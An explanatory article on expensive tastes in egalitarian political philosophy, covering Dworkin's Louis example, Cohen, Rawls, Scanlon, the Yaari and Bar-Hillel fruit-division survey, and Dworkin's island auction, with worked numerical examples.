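# Expensive Tastes and Responsibility for Cultivated Preferences

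## What an expensive taste is and why it troubles equality of welfare

In political philosophy, a person has an expensive taste if they need more resources than other people to reach the same level of welfare. The term belongs to a debate about what a just society should make equal. If the answer is welfare, people who need more to be equally well off should get more, which is awkward when they brought the need on themselves. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the standard example in *What Is Equality?* (1981). Louis lives in a society where everyone has the same welfare and, as it happens, the same wealth. He deliberately acquires refined tastes and now needs ancient claret and plovers' eggs to reach an ordinary level of welfare. On his old income he is worse off than everyone around him, so equality of welfare seems to require the others to give him some of their wealth.

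Dworkin answered no. So did the political philosopher G. A. Cohen in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice* (1989), though he rejected most of Dworkin's reasons. Neither thought Louis had done anything wrong. People cultivate tastes for many reasons, and Cohen thought that whether to do so was their own business. The two disagreed about why Louis should pay for his taste himself, and the answer determines what happens to many people who are much less comfortable than he is.

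### Equality of welfare as a rule

Equality of welfare, in Dworkin's formulation, requires society to transfer resources until no further transfer would leave people more equal in welfare. Its main rival, equality of resources, requires transfers until people's shares of the total resources are as equal as possible. Dworkin compared the two by imagining a wealthy father writing his will. One of his children is blind, one is a playboy with expensive tastes, one hopes to go into politics, one is a poet with humble needs and one is a sculptor who works in costly materials. If the children start out with roughly equal wealth, a father who wants to equalize their resources may well leave them equal sums, but one who wants to equalize their welfare has to consider what each child needs the money for.

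The welfare rule is attractive because money is worth having for what it does in people's lives. A society that equalizes money and ignores how people fare seems to confuse the means with the end. The rule also explains why the blind child should get more, which most people already believe.

Cohen distinguished two meanings of "welfare". The first is enjoyment, or more broadly any agreeable state of mind. The second is the satisfaction of preferences, which increases when the world comes to be as a person wants it, whether or not they ever find out. Cohen meant most of his arguments to hold for both meanings, but the difference sometimes matters a great deal. Dworkin mentioned the artist who works in constant misery and would still regard any other life as a failure. This artist gets very little enjoyment out of a normal income, but may be doing rather well in terms of satisfied preferences.

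The philosopher Richard Arneson (1989), in *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare*, adopted the preference reading and narrowed it. He counted only what people want for their own advantage, and only the preferences they would have after thinking clearly with full information. Someone who spends their savings on protecting whales for the whales' sake therefore does not have an expensive taste in his sense, however much it costs. Arneson also pointed out that equality of welfare presupposes a common scale for measuring how much better off one person is than another. The worked examples below assume such a scale.

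### Expensive does not mean luxurious

An expensive taste need not be a taste for luxury, although Louis's claret and plovers' eggs suggest that it is and make him easy to dislike. Cohen contrasted Louis with people who feel the cold, who need heavy sweaters and a great deal of fuel to be as warm as their neighbours are with much less. They have an expensive taste where warmth is concerned, because they need unusually large amounts of resources to reach ordinary comfort. Refusing to pay for any expensive taste would therefore mean refusing to help with their heating bills.

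A luxurious taste can also be cheap. Someone who loves champagne but is happy with one bottle a year may reach ordinary welfare on less than an ordinary income.

Whether a taste is expensive also depends on prices, as an example from Knight's *Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment* (2009) shows. Steve and Harry have £10 each. A steak costs £10 and a hamburger £2. Steve gets 10 units of welfare from a steak and 1 from a hamburger, while Harry gets 1 from a steak and 10 from a hamburger. Steve does best by buying one steak, which gives him 10 units, while Harry can buy five hamburgers and get 50. Knight describes Steve's taste as expensive because an average income buys him less than average welfare. If the two prices were swapped, Steve could buy five steaks and Harry only one hamburger, so Harry would have the expensive taste even though neither man's preferences had changed.

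### Two people and 120 units

The problem Louis poses for equality of welfare is easiest to see with two people. Ann and Ben share 120 units of resources, and each gets 1 unit of welfare from each unit of resources. Equal welfare therefore gives them 60 units each, for a welfare of 60. Ann then cultivates a taste that leaves her with only half a unit of welfare per unit of resources. Without a transfer, her welfare drops to 30 while Ben's stays at 60. Equality of welfare requires Ben to give Ann 20 units, so that she has 80, he has 40, and both have a welfare of 40.

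Ben has lost 20 units of welfare so that Ann would lose 20 instead of 30. Their combined welfare has fallen from 120 to 80. Without the transfer, it would have fallen to 90.

The general formula takes two lines. Let T be the total of resources, and let a and b be the rates at which Ann and Ben turn resources into welfare. To reach some level of welfare w, Ann needs w/a units of resources and Ben needs w/b. Those two amounts must add up to T, which gives

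w = T/(1/a + 1/b).

With a at one half and b at 1, w is 120/(2 + 1), or 40. If Ann's rate fell to one tenth, w would be 120/11, or about 11. Ann would then hold about 109 of the 120 units, and Ben about 11. The formula assumes that each unit of resources adds as much welfare as the one before it, which is not true of wine or most other things. Diminishing returns would change the figures, but the level of welfare that the two can share would still fall if Ann came to need more resources for every level of welfare.

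In a larger group, the same kind of loss is spread more thinly. Suppose 100 people share 6,000 units and all convert them to welfare at a rate of 1, so that each has welfare of 60. One of them then cultivates Ann's taste. With one term in the formula for each person, the common level becomes 6,000/101, or about 59.4. The cultivator now holds nearly 119 units, almost double the original share. Everyone's welfare drops by about 0.6, including the cultivator's, which would have dropped by 30 without the extra units.

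Equality of welfare also spreads the benefits of less expensive tastes. Cohen noted that people can satisfy more of their preferences by cultivating ones that are easier to satisfy. Suppose Ann had done that and doubled her rate to 2. The common level of welfare would rise to 80, with Ann needing only 40 units and Ben receiving the other 80. Under equality of welfare, then, people share the burdens and benefits of one another's tastes whether they want to or not.

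### The blind child and the champagne drinker

The reason for Ann's low rate makes no difference to this calculation. If blindness had halved the welfare she got from each unit of resources, equality of welfare would again give her 80 units and Ben 40, and most people would think the transfer fair. Dworkin argued that a blind child seems to have a good claim to more resources, while a person with champagne tastes, who also needs more than a beer drinker to be equally well off, does not. He placed the would-be politician and the sculptor somewhere between the two, which suggests that people are reacting to more than extravagance.

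A defender of equality of welfare could try to amend the rule so that it treats expensive tastes differently from handicaps. Dworkin considered two such amendments. One keeps equality of welfare in general but ignores shortfalls from certain sources, such as tastes in drink. The other corrects only shortfalls from listed sources, such as handicaps. Either amendment needs a principle for sorting the sources, and equality of welfare by itself does not supply one.

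*The Role of Welfare in an Egalitarian Metric*, a master's thesis on Dworkin, disputes that expensive tastes are a problem for equality of welfare. "Expensive" describes the quantity of resources a taste uses up, and someone who believes in equal welfare doesn't care about quantities of resources as such. Ann has 80 units and Ben has 40, but their welfare is equal, which is all the theory requires. On this view, people who object to Ann's 80 units already believed in equal resources before they heard the story. The thesis also argues, with some justification, that Dworkin biases his example by giving everyone equal wealth at the start, so that any help for Louis upsets a second equality that readers may care about.

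The point about question-begging is a good one, but Ben still has a complaint that he can state without mentioning resources: his welfare fell from 60 to 40 because of a project of Ann's in which he had no say. Pointing out that Ann's welfare fell just as far does not answer him, because she chose the project and he did not. Clayton (2002), in *Liberal Equality and Ethics*, describes Louis's case in the same terms, saying that equality of welfare finances his tastes by lowering everyone else's welfare. Ben's complaint does need a reason why Ann's role should count. Dworkin looked for that reason in the idea of a fair share of resources, defined without reference to welfare, while Arneson and Cohen looked for it in choice.

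### Choice, endorsement and foresight

Much of the later argument uses another of Dworkin's distinctions, between option luck and brute luck. Option luck is how a gamble turns out when the person could have declined it, as when an investor's shares fall. Brute luck is all other luck, such as being hit by a falling meteorite. Blindness from birth is brute luck, and so, for nearly everyone, is feeling the cold. Louis does not fit the distinction neatly, because he knew what he was taking on and so did not really gamble. Cohen dealt with this by contrasting bad luck with a fate that traces back to a person's own control, which plainly includes Louis's.

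Three questions remain, which discussions of Louis tend to conflate: whether he chose the taste, whether he endorses it or would rather be without it, and whether he could have foreseen what it would cost. Louis chose the taste, is glad to have it, and knew the price, so his case cannot show which of these facts counts against him.

Other cases separate choosing a taste, endorsing it and foreseeing its cost. Clayton mentions phylloxera, a pest that attacks vines, as something that might have made Louis's wine more expensive. Suppose Louis acquired his taste while claret was still cheap and nobody expected trouble, and the pest struck later. Then he chose the taste and endorses it, but could not have foreseen the cost. Arneson describes two poor tribes that receive the same subsidy. One uses a psychedelic made from the peyote cactus in its traditional ceremonies, the other uses a drink made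 from a different cactus, and the price of the psychedelic suddenly soars. Members of the first tribe presumably grew up with their religion and did not choose it. They affirm it wholeheartedly, and Arneson saw no inconsistency in their also asking for a larger subsidy. A smoker who took up cigarettes knowing the price, and who now wishes the craving would go away, chose the taste and foresaw its cost but does not endorse it.

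The table shows whether each answer, taken alone as the test, would support a claim to extra resources.

| Case | Pay if the holder did not choose the taste | Pay if the holder does not endorse it | Pay if the holder could not foresee its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Louis, who knew the price | No | No | No |
| Louis, if the pest came later | No | No | Yes |
| The peyote tribe | Yes | No | Yes |
| The regretful smoker | No | Yes | No |

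Dworkin made endorsement decisive. He would compensate for a taste only when its holder regards it as a craving and wishes it gone. Arneson made choice decisive, as did Cohen in 1989, when he wrote that egalitarians do not finance expensive tastes "which people choose to develop". The foresight test comes from a later essay of Cohen's, *Expensive Taste Rides Again*. Knight reports that Cohen held there that what matters is whether people are responsible for their tastes being expensive, not whether they are responsible for having them. Cohen added that he had made this clear elsewhere in the 1989 paper.

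## Rawls and Scanlon on responsibility for ends and the urgency of needs

Eight years before the Louis example appeared, the economist Kenneth Arrow (1973) used the example of plovers' eggs and old claret to criticize the philosopher John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, published two years earlier. Rawls wanted to compare people's positions by their shares of what he called primary goods, things that people need whatever else they want, rather than by how satisfied they were. In *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, Arrow pointed out the odd result that, on this method, a person who is satisfied with water and soy flour and a person who is desperate without the claret and the eggs are equally well off if they have the same income.

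Rawls accepted the result and defended it on the ground that people are responsible for their own aims. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon reached a similar conclusion with an argument that does not depend on who is responsible for a taste.

### Primary goods and Arrow's challenge

Rawls (1982), in *Social Unity and Primary Goods*, listed five kinds of primary goods: basic liberties such as freedom of thought and conscience; freedom of movement and choice of occupation; the powers that go with positions of responsibility; income and wealth; and the social bases of self-respect, which are the features of institutions that people normally need to have a lively sense of their own worth. Everyone is to have the same basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity. Beyond that, inequalities are just only if they bring the greatest benefit to the people who have least, which Rawls called the difference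 principle. He often simplified by letting income and wealth stand for all the goods the difference principle covers, and the examples below do the same.

Rawls had a political reason for measuring people's positions in this way. Citizens of a free society disagree about what makes a life good, so he thought they would never agree on how to compare the success of their lives. But they can agree on what anyone needs to form, revise and pursue a view of the good life. Officials can also check a person's income or legal rights without asking about their state of mind.

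Once Ann had cultivated her expensive taste, equality of welfare required moving 20 of Ben's 60 units to her. Rawls would leave them with 60 units each, which would make Ann's welfare 30 and Ben's 60.

Arrow objected that Rawls had assumed away the difficulty of comparing people's welfare. He was not defending equality of welfare, since he doubted that anyone could measure welfare well enough to compare two people when a person's choices reveal only the order of their preferences. As a more serious example than the claret, he described a haemophiliac who needed about $4,000 worth of treatment a year to be nearly as safe from bleeding as other people. Is the haemophiliac as well off as a healthy person with the same income? Rawls could add health to his list of primary goods, but he would then have to decide how much income a given amount of health is worth, and people differ about that just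 as they differ about wine. Arrow thought that weighing several primary goods against one another was in principle as hard as comparing welfare directly.

Rawls treated the haemophiliac and the person with expensive tastes differently. He set the haemophiliac aside by assuming, for the time being, that everyone's physical and mental capacities fall within a normal range. He hoped that legislators could settle what society owes people for ordinary illness, and admitted that he might have to abandon the idea of primary goods if they could not. This was a fair concession, but Rawls still needed a reason to treat medical needs and expensive tastes differently, which a list of primary goods does not provide. His reason in the case of tastes was that people are responsible for them.

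### Control and accountability

Rawls had sketched his answer in 1975 and revised it in 1982. He first put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to compensate the lover of expensive wines. Citizens have "some part in forming and cultivating" their preferences, so the advocate of compensation has to show that it would be unreasonable to hold the wine lover responsible for his. Rawls thought anyone who argued this would be treating citizens as "passive carriers of desires". He also thought compensation would be unfair to people with modest tastes. They have presumably adjusted their likes and dislikes to the income they could expect, and they would get less because other people had lacked foresight or self-discipline.

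This rests on what Rawls called a social division of responsibility. Citizens together guarantee everyone the basic liberties, fair opportunity and a fair share of the other primary goods, and each citizen adjusts their aims to the share they can expect. Wanting something badly gives no one a claim to it. Rawls compared this to religious toleration, where the strength of a majority's conviction gives it no right to restrict other people's worship.

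Two claims are mixed together here. The first is that people control their tastes, because they could have formed different ones or could change those they have. The second is that people may properly be held accountable for their tastes, so that they bear the cost instead of everyone else. Cohen noticed that Rawls put less weight on control and more on accountability in a later reply to Arrow, circulated in 1986.

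The difference matters for people who did not choose their tastes. Suppose one woman cultivated a love of plovers' eggs at thirty, while another grew up eating them regularly. Only the first controlled how her taste formed. Rawls can still hold both accountable, because each knows what income to expect and can plan her life around it. The second woman's case therefore refutes the claim that people control how their tastes form, but not the claim that they are accountable for them.

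Accountability needs its own justification. Rawls's is that his division of responsibility protects each citizen's share from the unreasonable demands of others. Ben can count on his share of 60 under Rawls's rule, whereas under equality of welfare he would not know how much he might lose next year if Ann's tastes changed.

This is a good reason for having fixed shares, but it doesn't determine which claims to exclude. Ben would be just as secure if society refused to help the blind, and hardly anyone thinks that is a reason to refuse. Rawls's argument also relies partly on control. He assumed that citizens can "regulate and revise" their aims in the light of what they expect to receive, and said that holding them responsible is plausible only if they can. So his argument is weakest for people who did not choose their tastes and can do little about them now, such as those who feel the cold,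 who can budget for heating but cannot choose to feel warm.

### Why charge for tastes and not reward effort?

Cohen thought that Rawls's view of tastes clashed with Rawls's view of hard work. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls rejected the idea that people deserve more because they try harder. He argued that people's willingness to make an effort depends partly on their natural ability and the alternatives open to them, and he saw "no way to discount for their greater good fortune".

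The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick took Rawls to mean that circumstances wholly determine effort, and replied that this view of human beings was a poor basis for a theory of their dignity. On that reading, Rawls would flatly contradict himself when he holds people responsible for their tastes. Cohen thought Nozick had misread Rawls, who wrote only that circumstances influence effort, so people may still deserve some credit for it. But Cohen still found it inconsistent to deny people any reward for effort, for which they are partly responsible, while making them pay the full cost of their tastes, for which they are at most partly responsible.

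Some invented figures make the complaint easier to see. Carla works unusually hard and produces 40 extra units. Ann's expensive taste lowers her welfare by 30. Suppose that luck accounts for half of Carla's effort and half of Ann's taste. If responsibility settled the matter, Carla would have a claim to 20 of the extra units, and Ann would bear 15 of the loss. Rawls gives Carla nothing on account of her effort and leaves Ann with the whole 30. (Carla may still earn more than other people under the difference principle, but only because her higher pay benefits those who have least.)

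A Rawlsian can answer that the two cases look different only because Cohen measures one in resources and the other in welfare. Suppose everyone starts with an equal share of income. Carla asks for more because she tried hard, and Ann because her tastes are costly. Officials cannot tell how much of Carla's effort or Ann's tastes is due to luck, so they adjust neither share. On this account, Ann's loss is not a penalty for bad character, because society gave her the same share as everyone else without inquiring further.

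Arneson, in *Rawls, Responsibility, and Distributive Justice*, supports the part of this reply that concerns effort. He reads Rawls as arguing that what people are and are not responsible for is so mixed together that public institutions cannot reliably tell the two apart. The reply also fits a contrast that White (2016) draws in *Justice and Solidarity*. Luck egalitarians want to find out what people are responsible for and then make distribution follow it, whereas Rawls settles fair shares first and derives from them what people must answer for. White doubts that anyone can work out responsibility without already relying on a theory of justice. Long, in *Luck Egalitarianism, Responsibility, and Political Liberalism*, borrows from Rawls to build an account of responsibility that takes no side on free will, though he offers it to luck egalitarians as a repair to their view.

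The reply answers the charge of inconsistency, I think successfully as far as the two refusals go, but at some cost to Rawls.

Rawls can no longer explain Ann's position by her lack of foresight or self-discipline, because officials do not know whether she lacked either. Cohen also answered the practical difficulty by arguing that if the deserving share of effort is unknown, a rate somewhere between zero and 100 per cent would be closer to the truth than zero. This answer works less well for tastes, because a partial subsidy still requires someone to measure how much welfare Ann has lost, and Rawls thought citizens would never agree on a measure.

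Arneson raises a different problem, based on a taste for leisure. Someone talented and charming may prefer free time to money and end up with a low income. Rawls's difference principle, applied to income alone, counts this person among the worst off, together with people who can barely find work. Rawls responded by proposing to treat leisure as a primary good, so that people who choose not to work count as already having a larger share. This resolves the example, but it also means that Rawls changed the list of primary goods in response to a judgment about choice.

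### Scanlon's argument from urgency

In *Preference and urgency*, Scanlon (1975) asked how strong a claim people have on strangers for help. On a subjective standard, the strength of the claim depends only on the preferences of the people affected. Scanlon argued that most people use an objective standard, which ranks interests by what they are interests in.

Scanlon's best-known example, which Cohen quotes, is a man who would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Suppose strangers can spare 20 units, enough to pay for either his food or the stone for his monument. A subjective standard would favor the stone because the man ranks it first. Scanlon thought that, despite this preference, a claim to help with getting enough to eat is stronger than the man's claim to help with the monument, even if both would cost other people the same. He allowed that the man might have some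 claim to help with the monument too.

The example suggests that strength of preference does not settle the strength of a claim. Scanlon then considered an explanation he found in Rawls, that preferences are too nearly voluntary to support claims on others. Nobody can simply decide to want something else, but people can change their preferences over time, and some deliberately develop expensive ones. If this explained why such preferences have weak claims, Scanlon reasoned, it would matter how a particular preference arose. He thought it did not. One person consciously takes up a costly activity, another drifts into it through chance encounters, and their claims to help in pursuing it seem equally strong. (He made an exception for someone who comes to see the interest as a crippling obsession and wants help getting rid of it.)

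Scanlon concluded that choice was a sign of something else. Cohen sets out the reasoning in four steps:

1. People sometimes choose to develop a certain interest.
2. It is therefore the kind of interest that a person could develop by choice.
3. It is therefore an interest that might not have arisen, which makes it peripheral from an objective point of view.
4. It therefore has no urgent claim, whether or not this particular person chose it.

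Cohen attacked the premise that the origins of a taste do not matter. He imagined two people with the same expensive interest, which neither can now get rid of. One took it up deliberately, knowing what it would cost, while the other acquired it unawares or before anyone could have foreseen that it would become expensive. Cohen thought the second person had the better claim. We might help the first out of charity, he wrote, but it would be much harder to say that justice requires it.

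Many readers will agree with him about the pair, particularly if there is only enough money to help one. But the example varies only the origin of the interest, so it cannot show that origin matters more than urgency. Someone could rank claims by urgency first and use origins to decide between equally urgent ones. They would have to reject Scanlon's view that origins are irrelevant, but could keep his view of the monument.

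A separate problem is that an interest can be urgent even though it might not have arisen. A climber who breaks a leg urgently needs a surgeon, though she would not have needed one if she had stayed at home. Scanlon could reply that everyone has an interest in being able to walk, and that surgery is merely what this interest requires today. But a defender of Louis can likewise say that, although few people need claret, nearly everyone has an interest in enjoying what they eat and drink. Almost any interest can be described narrowly enough that it might not have arisen, or broadly enough that everybody shares it.

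Scanlon met this problem when he considered religion. Not everyone is religious, yet most people think a claim to practise one's religion without interference is urgent. He suggested that it is urgent because "religion or something like it" has a central place in everyone's life. Cohen asked how this other thing was supposed to be like religion. If the likeness is that both matter enormously to the person, Scanlon has returned to the subjective standard. If it is something else, Cohen could not see what every normal life contains that resembles religion in the relevant way.

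Rawls chose the level of description by asking what citizens need in order to form, revise and pursue any view of the good life. They need liberty of conscience, so believers and unbelievers alike have it, but believers must pay for a monument out of their own income. Cohen was unpersuaded about the money, and saw nothing obviously strange in a believer asking for a subsidy because his form of worship happens to be expensive. He would refuse the subsidy only if the religion demanded a monument because of its expense, since the believer would then not want to be relieved of the cost.

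May (1995), in *Equality, Resources and Primary Goods*, argues that Scanlon's ranking of interests justifies Rawls's list and also separates handicaps from expensive tastes. The ranking seems to do better than the list alone. Keeping warm is a central interest by any reasonable account, so people who feel the cold could claim more fuel, whereas equal incomes would leave them uncomfortable. But the ranking still lacks an independent argument, and Scanlon considered the reasons for using objective standards inconclusive and possibly circular.

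### Grapefruit and avocados

Scanlon and Cohen both appealed to what people would think about their examples, but they disagreed about what people would think. Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984), in *On Dividing Justly*, asked people directly. Their main respondents were applicants to the Hebrew University in Jerusalem between 1978 and 1980, mostly aged 18 to 23 and born in Israel. They added a single question to the end of the entrance examination and allowed five minutes for it.

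Yaari and Bar-Hillel asked for a just division of 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados between Jones and Smith, who cannot trade afterwards. In the version about needs, both men care about the fruit only as a source of a vitamin. Jones's body gets 100 milligrams from each grapefruit and nothing from avocados, while Smith's gets 50 milligrams from each piece of either fruit. Giving Jones 8 grapefruit and Smith everything else gives each man 800 milligrams. Yaari and Bar-Hillel then lowered Smith's figure to 20 milligrams and to 9.1, so he needed more and more fruit to get as much of the vitamin as Jones.

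The version about tastes uses the same numbers. Jones likes grapefruit, will pay up to $1 a pound for them and detests avocados. Smith likes both fruits equally and will pay up to 50 cents a pound, or 20 cents in a second variant. The two men are in the same tax bracket. In a further version, they differ only in their beliefs about the fruit's vitamin content.

The table gives the percentage of respondents who chose each division. A dash means the division was not among the listed options. Except in the first row, Smith gets all the avocados and the remaining grapefruit.

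| Division | Needs, 50 mg | Needs, 20 mg | Needs, 9.1 mg | Tastes, 50 cents | Tastes, 20 cents | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six of each fruit to each man | 8 | 4 | 17 | 9 | 12 | 34 |
| 2 grapefruit to Jones | – | – | 38 | – | – | – |
| 4 grapefruit to Jones | – | 82 | – | – | 6 | – |
| 6 grapefruit to Jones | 0 | 4 | 27 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 8 grapefruit to Jones | 82 | 7 | 6 | 28 | 28 | 51 |
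| 9 grapefruit to Jones | 8 | – | – | 24 | – | 4 |
| 12 grapefruit to Jones | 2 | 3 | 12 | 35 | 47 | 7 |
| Number of respondents | 163 | 146 | 52 | 122 | 102 | 145 |

When Smith's body made poor use of the fruit, 82 per cent chose to give him enough to equalize the vitamins, whether he got 50 milligrams from it or only 20. When the same numbers described his tastes, support for the equalizing division was 28 per cent in the first variant and 6 per cent in the second. Support was limited even for needs. When Smith got only 9.1 milligrams, equalizing would have left Jones with 2 grapefruit, and only 38 per cent chose to do so.

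These results count against any theory based only on how much welfare each division produces, because the needs and tastes versions are identical in that respect. They support Rawls less than they first appear to, because few respondents ignored tastes and gave each man six of each fruit. The most popular answer in the tastes version gave Jones all the grapefruit and Smith all the avocados, which is the division the men would reach if they started with equal shares and traded one for one. This division also produces the most total welfare, so we cannot tell from the percentages which of these reasons, if either, led people to choose it.

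The answers also leave open whether Scanlon or Cohen is right. Respondents treated Smith's metabolism and his tastes differently without being told how he acquired either, as Scanlon would expect. But they may have assumed that Smith could change his tastes and not his metabolism, which would fit Cohen's view. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to keep the taste the same and vary whether Smith had cultivated it.

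Smith is also an imperfect stand-in for Louis, who is miserable on ordinary food. A man who will pay only 20 cents a pound for fruit may not care much about fruit, and may be happy with the rest of his life. The needs version measures something plainly important to both men, while the tastes version measures willingness to pay, so some of the difference between the versions may come from what each one measures.

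There is also reason for caution about Yaari and Bar-Hillel's result on needs. In a second vitamin problem, they kept the possible combinations of benefit to the two men exactly the same, but Jones now needed some of both fruits. Only 37 per cent of 110 respondents chose the equalizing division, compared with 82 per cent in the first problem. People were evidently responding to details of the story as well as to the difference between needs and tastes.

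### Later experiments and the weight of survey answers

Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division*, review later research on related questions and report that recipients' needs influence people's choices in some settings, while merit does in others. They also cite evidence that preferences among principles vary with culture, and that people favour different principles in the abstract than in concrete cases.

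In their own experiment, run on the online platform Mechanical Turk, participants imagined themselves as pirates sharing treasure and judged their own shares. The experiment did not compare needs with tastes. Participants were more likely to find a share fair when they could see what everyone had received, when they did not know how the others valued it, and when they were asked whether the share was acceptable rather than whether they wanted to swap with another pirate. If wording changes answers this much, the exact percentages from the fruit questions deserve little weight, although wording alone seems unlikely to explain a fall from 82 per cent to 6.

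Yaari and Bar-Hillel acknowledged that they had no evidence that respondents would divide real fruit in the same way, and that an examination might encourage people to look for a correct solution. Lecture audiences, many of them trained in economics, gave similar answers in a more relaxed setting. Yaari and Bar-Hillel regarded such judgments as evidence for testing a theory of justice, following Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium, in which people revise principles and judgments in light of each other until they fit. That method also allows people to reject a popular judgment that conflicts with a good theory.

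The version about beliefs contains a judgment that may deserve overruling. Jones thinks each grapefruit has 100 milligrams of the vitamin and avocados have none, while Smith thinks each fruit has 50. At least one of them is wrong. Yet 51 per cent of respondents gave Jones 8 grapefruit, apparently because each man would then believe he was getting 800 milligrams. Yaari and Bar-Hillel put the same question to 44 economists and graduate students, who had several weeks to think about it. More than half also chose that division, explaining that it gave both men the highest equal amount of the vitamin.

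## Dworkin's equal shares and the test of identification

Dworkin accepted that Louis had a choice about liking claret, but thought this couldn't explain why Louis should pay for it himself until someone had said what his fair share of resources was. If an employer cheated Louis of half his income and he spent the other half on claret, he could still claim the missing money. A person's choices count against a request for more only if the person already had a fair share. According to Cohen, Dworkin argued that we must define this share without reference to welfare.

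Dworkin had reached a similar conclusion when he asked what it would mean for two lives to be equally successful overall. He imagined Jack and Jill, who have the same resources, similar jobs and about the same enjoyment from day to day. Jack thinks any busy, ordinary life is full of value, while Jill, influenced by Nietzsche, thinks hers has very little. Nobody would transfer money from Jack to Jill for this reason, since they differ in their philosophy and not in how they live. Dworkin concluded that one life is less successful than another, in a sense that matters to equality, only if the person living it has more to reasonably regret. But nobody can reasonably regret missing the life they would have had with an unfairly large share of the world's resources, so we must know Jill's fair share before we can work out what she can reasonably regret. If her fair share is an equal share of resources,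 giving her more to equalize regret gives her more than the fair share used to calculate that regret.

Cohen agreed that anyone who refuses Louis has some view about fair shares, but he saw no reason why that view should ignore welfare. Perhaps shares are fair when they give people equal opportunities for welfare. Ann and Ben had equal opportunities until she gave up part of hers by cultivating her taste, so 60 units is still her fair share. An egalitarian who cares only about opportunities for welfare can refuse her the extra 20 units, just as Dworkin would.

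Cohen gave the same answer to the argument about regret, where it works only for some meanings of welfare. We can compare people's opportunities for enjoyment, or for satisfied preferences, without knowing their fair shares. We cannot do this if welfare means overall success measured by reasonable regret, because the measurement itself requires a fair share. Cohen had set that meaning aside, so his own view escapes the circle. Dworkin therefore needed a positive reason for measuring fair shares in resources, and he offered one in the second part of *What Is Equality?*

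### The island auction

Dworkin imagined shipwrecked people on an uninhabited island with plentiful resources, where rescue is unlikely to come soon. They agree that nobody has a prior claim to the resources and that they should divide them equally. They also accept what Dworkin called the envy test, under which a division is not equal if, once it is complete, anyone would prefer someone else's bundle of resources to their own. Envy here means only that preference, not a feeling.

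A division can pass the test and still be unfair. In a case that May describes, the islanders appoint a divider, who trades the whole stock to a neighbouring island for claret and plovers' eggs. If everyone then gets the same amount of both, nobody would want to swap shares. But an islander who hates both has a reasonable complaint, because the divider has chosen goods that suit other people.

Dworkin's remedy was an auction in which everyone starts with the same number of clamshells to bid with. The auctioneer sorts the island's goods into lots, splits a lot when anyone wants to bid for part of it, and proposes a price for each. If several people want a lot at that price, or nobody does, the auctioneer tries another price. This continues until every lot has exactly one buyer and nobody wants to run the auction again with different lots.

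The result passes the envy test. At the final prices, Ann buys the bundle she likes best among those she can afford. She could also have bought Ben's bundle, because he had the same number of clamshells to spend. She chose her own instead, so she does not prefer his. The argument depends on equal budgets, because if Ben had started with more clamshells than Ann, his bundle might have cost more than she could pay.

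The auction also gives Dworkin a measure of how much of the available resources a person's life uses. Nobody else can drink the claret Louis drinks, and how much this matters depends on how badly other people wanted it. His claret costs him what they would have paid for it or for the land used to produce it. If plovers' eggs were plentiful and nobody else would eat them, he could have them for almost nothing, whatever his reasons for liking them. Pomona College's *Dworkin’s Auction* (2018), a set of course notes, gives the example of a tiny apartment in Manhattan and a large ranch in Wyoming, which can be equal shares because so many people want to live in Manhattan.

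Measured in this way, shares are equal when other people give up as much for one as for another. Pounds of food or acres of land would be a poor measure because they don't reflect what others have given up. Dworkin thinks welfare would be a poor measure too, because it reflects only what the owner gets out of a share.

### Claret, beer and other people's tastes

Suppose A, B and C have 60 clamshells each, and the island has 60 units of claret and 60 of beer. A wants only claret, while B and C want only beer. A spends 60 clamshells on all the claret, so claret costs 1 clamshell a unit. B and C together spend 120 on all the beer, so beer costs 2. C then comes to want only claret. The last row of the table adds a subsidy that doubles C's budget.

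| Situation | Price of claret | Price of beer | A gets | B gets | C gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C wants beer | 1 | 2 | 60 claret | 30 beer | 30 beer |
| C wants claret | 2 | 1 | 30 claret | 60 beer | 30 claret |
| C wants claret and has 120 clamshells | 3 | 1 | 20 claret | 60 beer | 40 claret |

At the start, beer is the expensive taste. B and C each get half as much to drink as A because they compete for the beer, while A has the claret to himself. When C's taste changes from beer to claret, A loses 30 units of claret and B gains 30 units of beer, though neither has done anything and every budget is still 60. C still gets 30 units, but now of claret.

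A's loss gives him the same complaint about C that Ben had about Ann under equality of welfare. Equality of resources therefore protects people's budgets, but it doesn't protect them from the effects of one another's tastes. A was entitled to 60 clamshells, which bought 60 units of claret only as long as nobody else wanted any. Dworkin treated other people's tastes, along with the island's soil and climate, as background facts that determine what anything costs. As May explains, compensating people for those facts would leave the islanders with no fixed point from which to value resources.

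The subsidy, by contrast, produces a division that fails the envy test. Suppose each unit of claret gives A one unit of welfare and C only half a unit. With equal budgets they have 30 units of claret each, for a welfare of 30 and 15. To make the two equally well off, society has to double C's budget. C then gets 40 units and A gets 20, so both have a welfare of 20, but A would now rather have C's bundle. A lost 30 units of claret when C developed the taste and could bid on equal terms, and loses another 10 under the subsidy because C can bid twice as much.

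This seems to be Dworkin's best explanation of why Louis should not get more money. Louis may bid up the price of claret, but not with a larger budget than everyone else's. The explanation doesn't depend on choice, so it applies equally to a C who woke up one day unable to stand beer. Cohen and Dworkin disagreed on the further question of whether such a person should bear bad luck in prices.

### How much the auction can prove

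The auction leads to a division without envy, but the two are less closely connected than Dworkin's story suggests, because the islanders could avoid envy without an auction. They could give everyone 20 units of claret and 20 of beer. Nobody can prefer a bundle identical to their own, so this division passes the envy test, although it wastes half of what everyone gets. They could also start from the first row of the table and pour 30 units of A's claret into the sea, which would leave each of the three with 30 units of a drink they like and no envy.

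Unlike the envy test alone, the auction ensures that nothing is wasted and that everyone's tastes shape the bundles. Avoiding waste is usually a matter of efficiency, which Dworkin was careful to keep apart from equality. His case is better for tastes, since the islander who hates claret and eggs complains of unequal treatment, not waste. But this complaint goes beyond envy, so someone can accept the envy test without accepting that market prices are the only fair measure of a share.

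Equal budgets don't guarantee success either. Suppose the island has one house, which all three people want more than anything else. At any price up to 60 clamshells there are three buyers, and at any higher price there are none, so the market never clears. If the auctioneer draws lots for the house, the two losers will envy the winner. A class at Pomona College also found that bidders can hide what they are willing to pay in order to force a better offer, and that the auction requires people to know their ambitions in life at a single moment.

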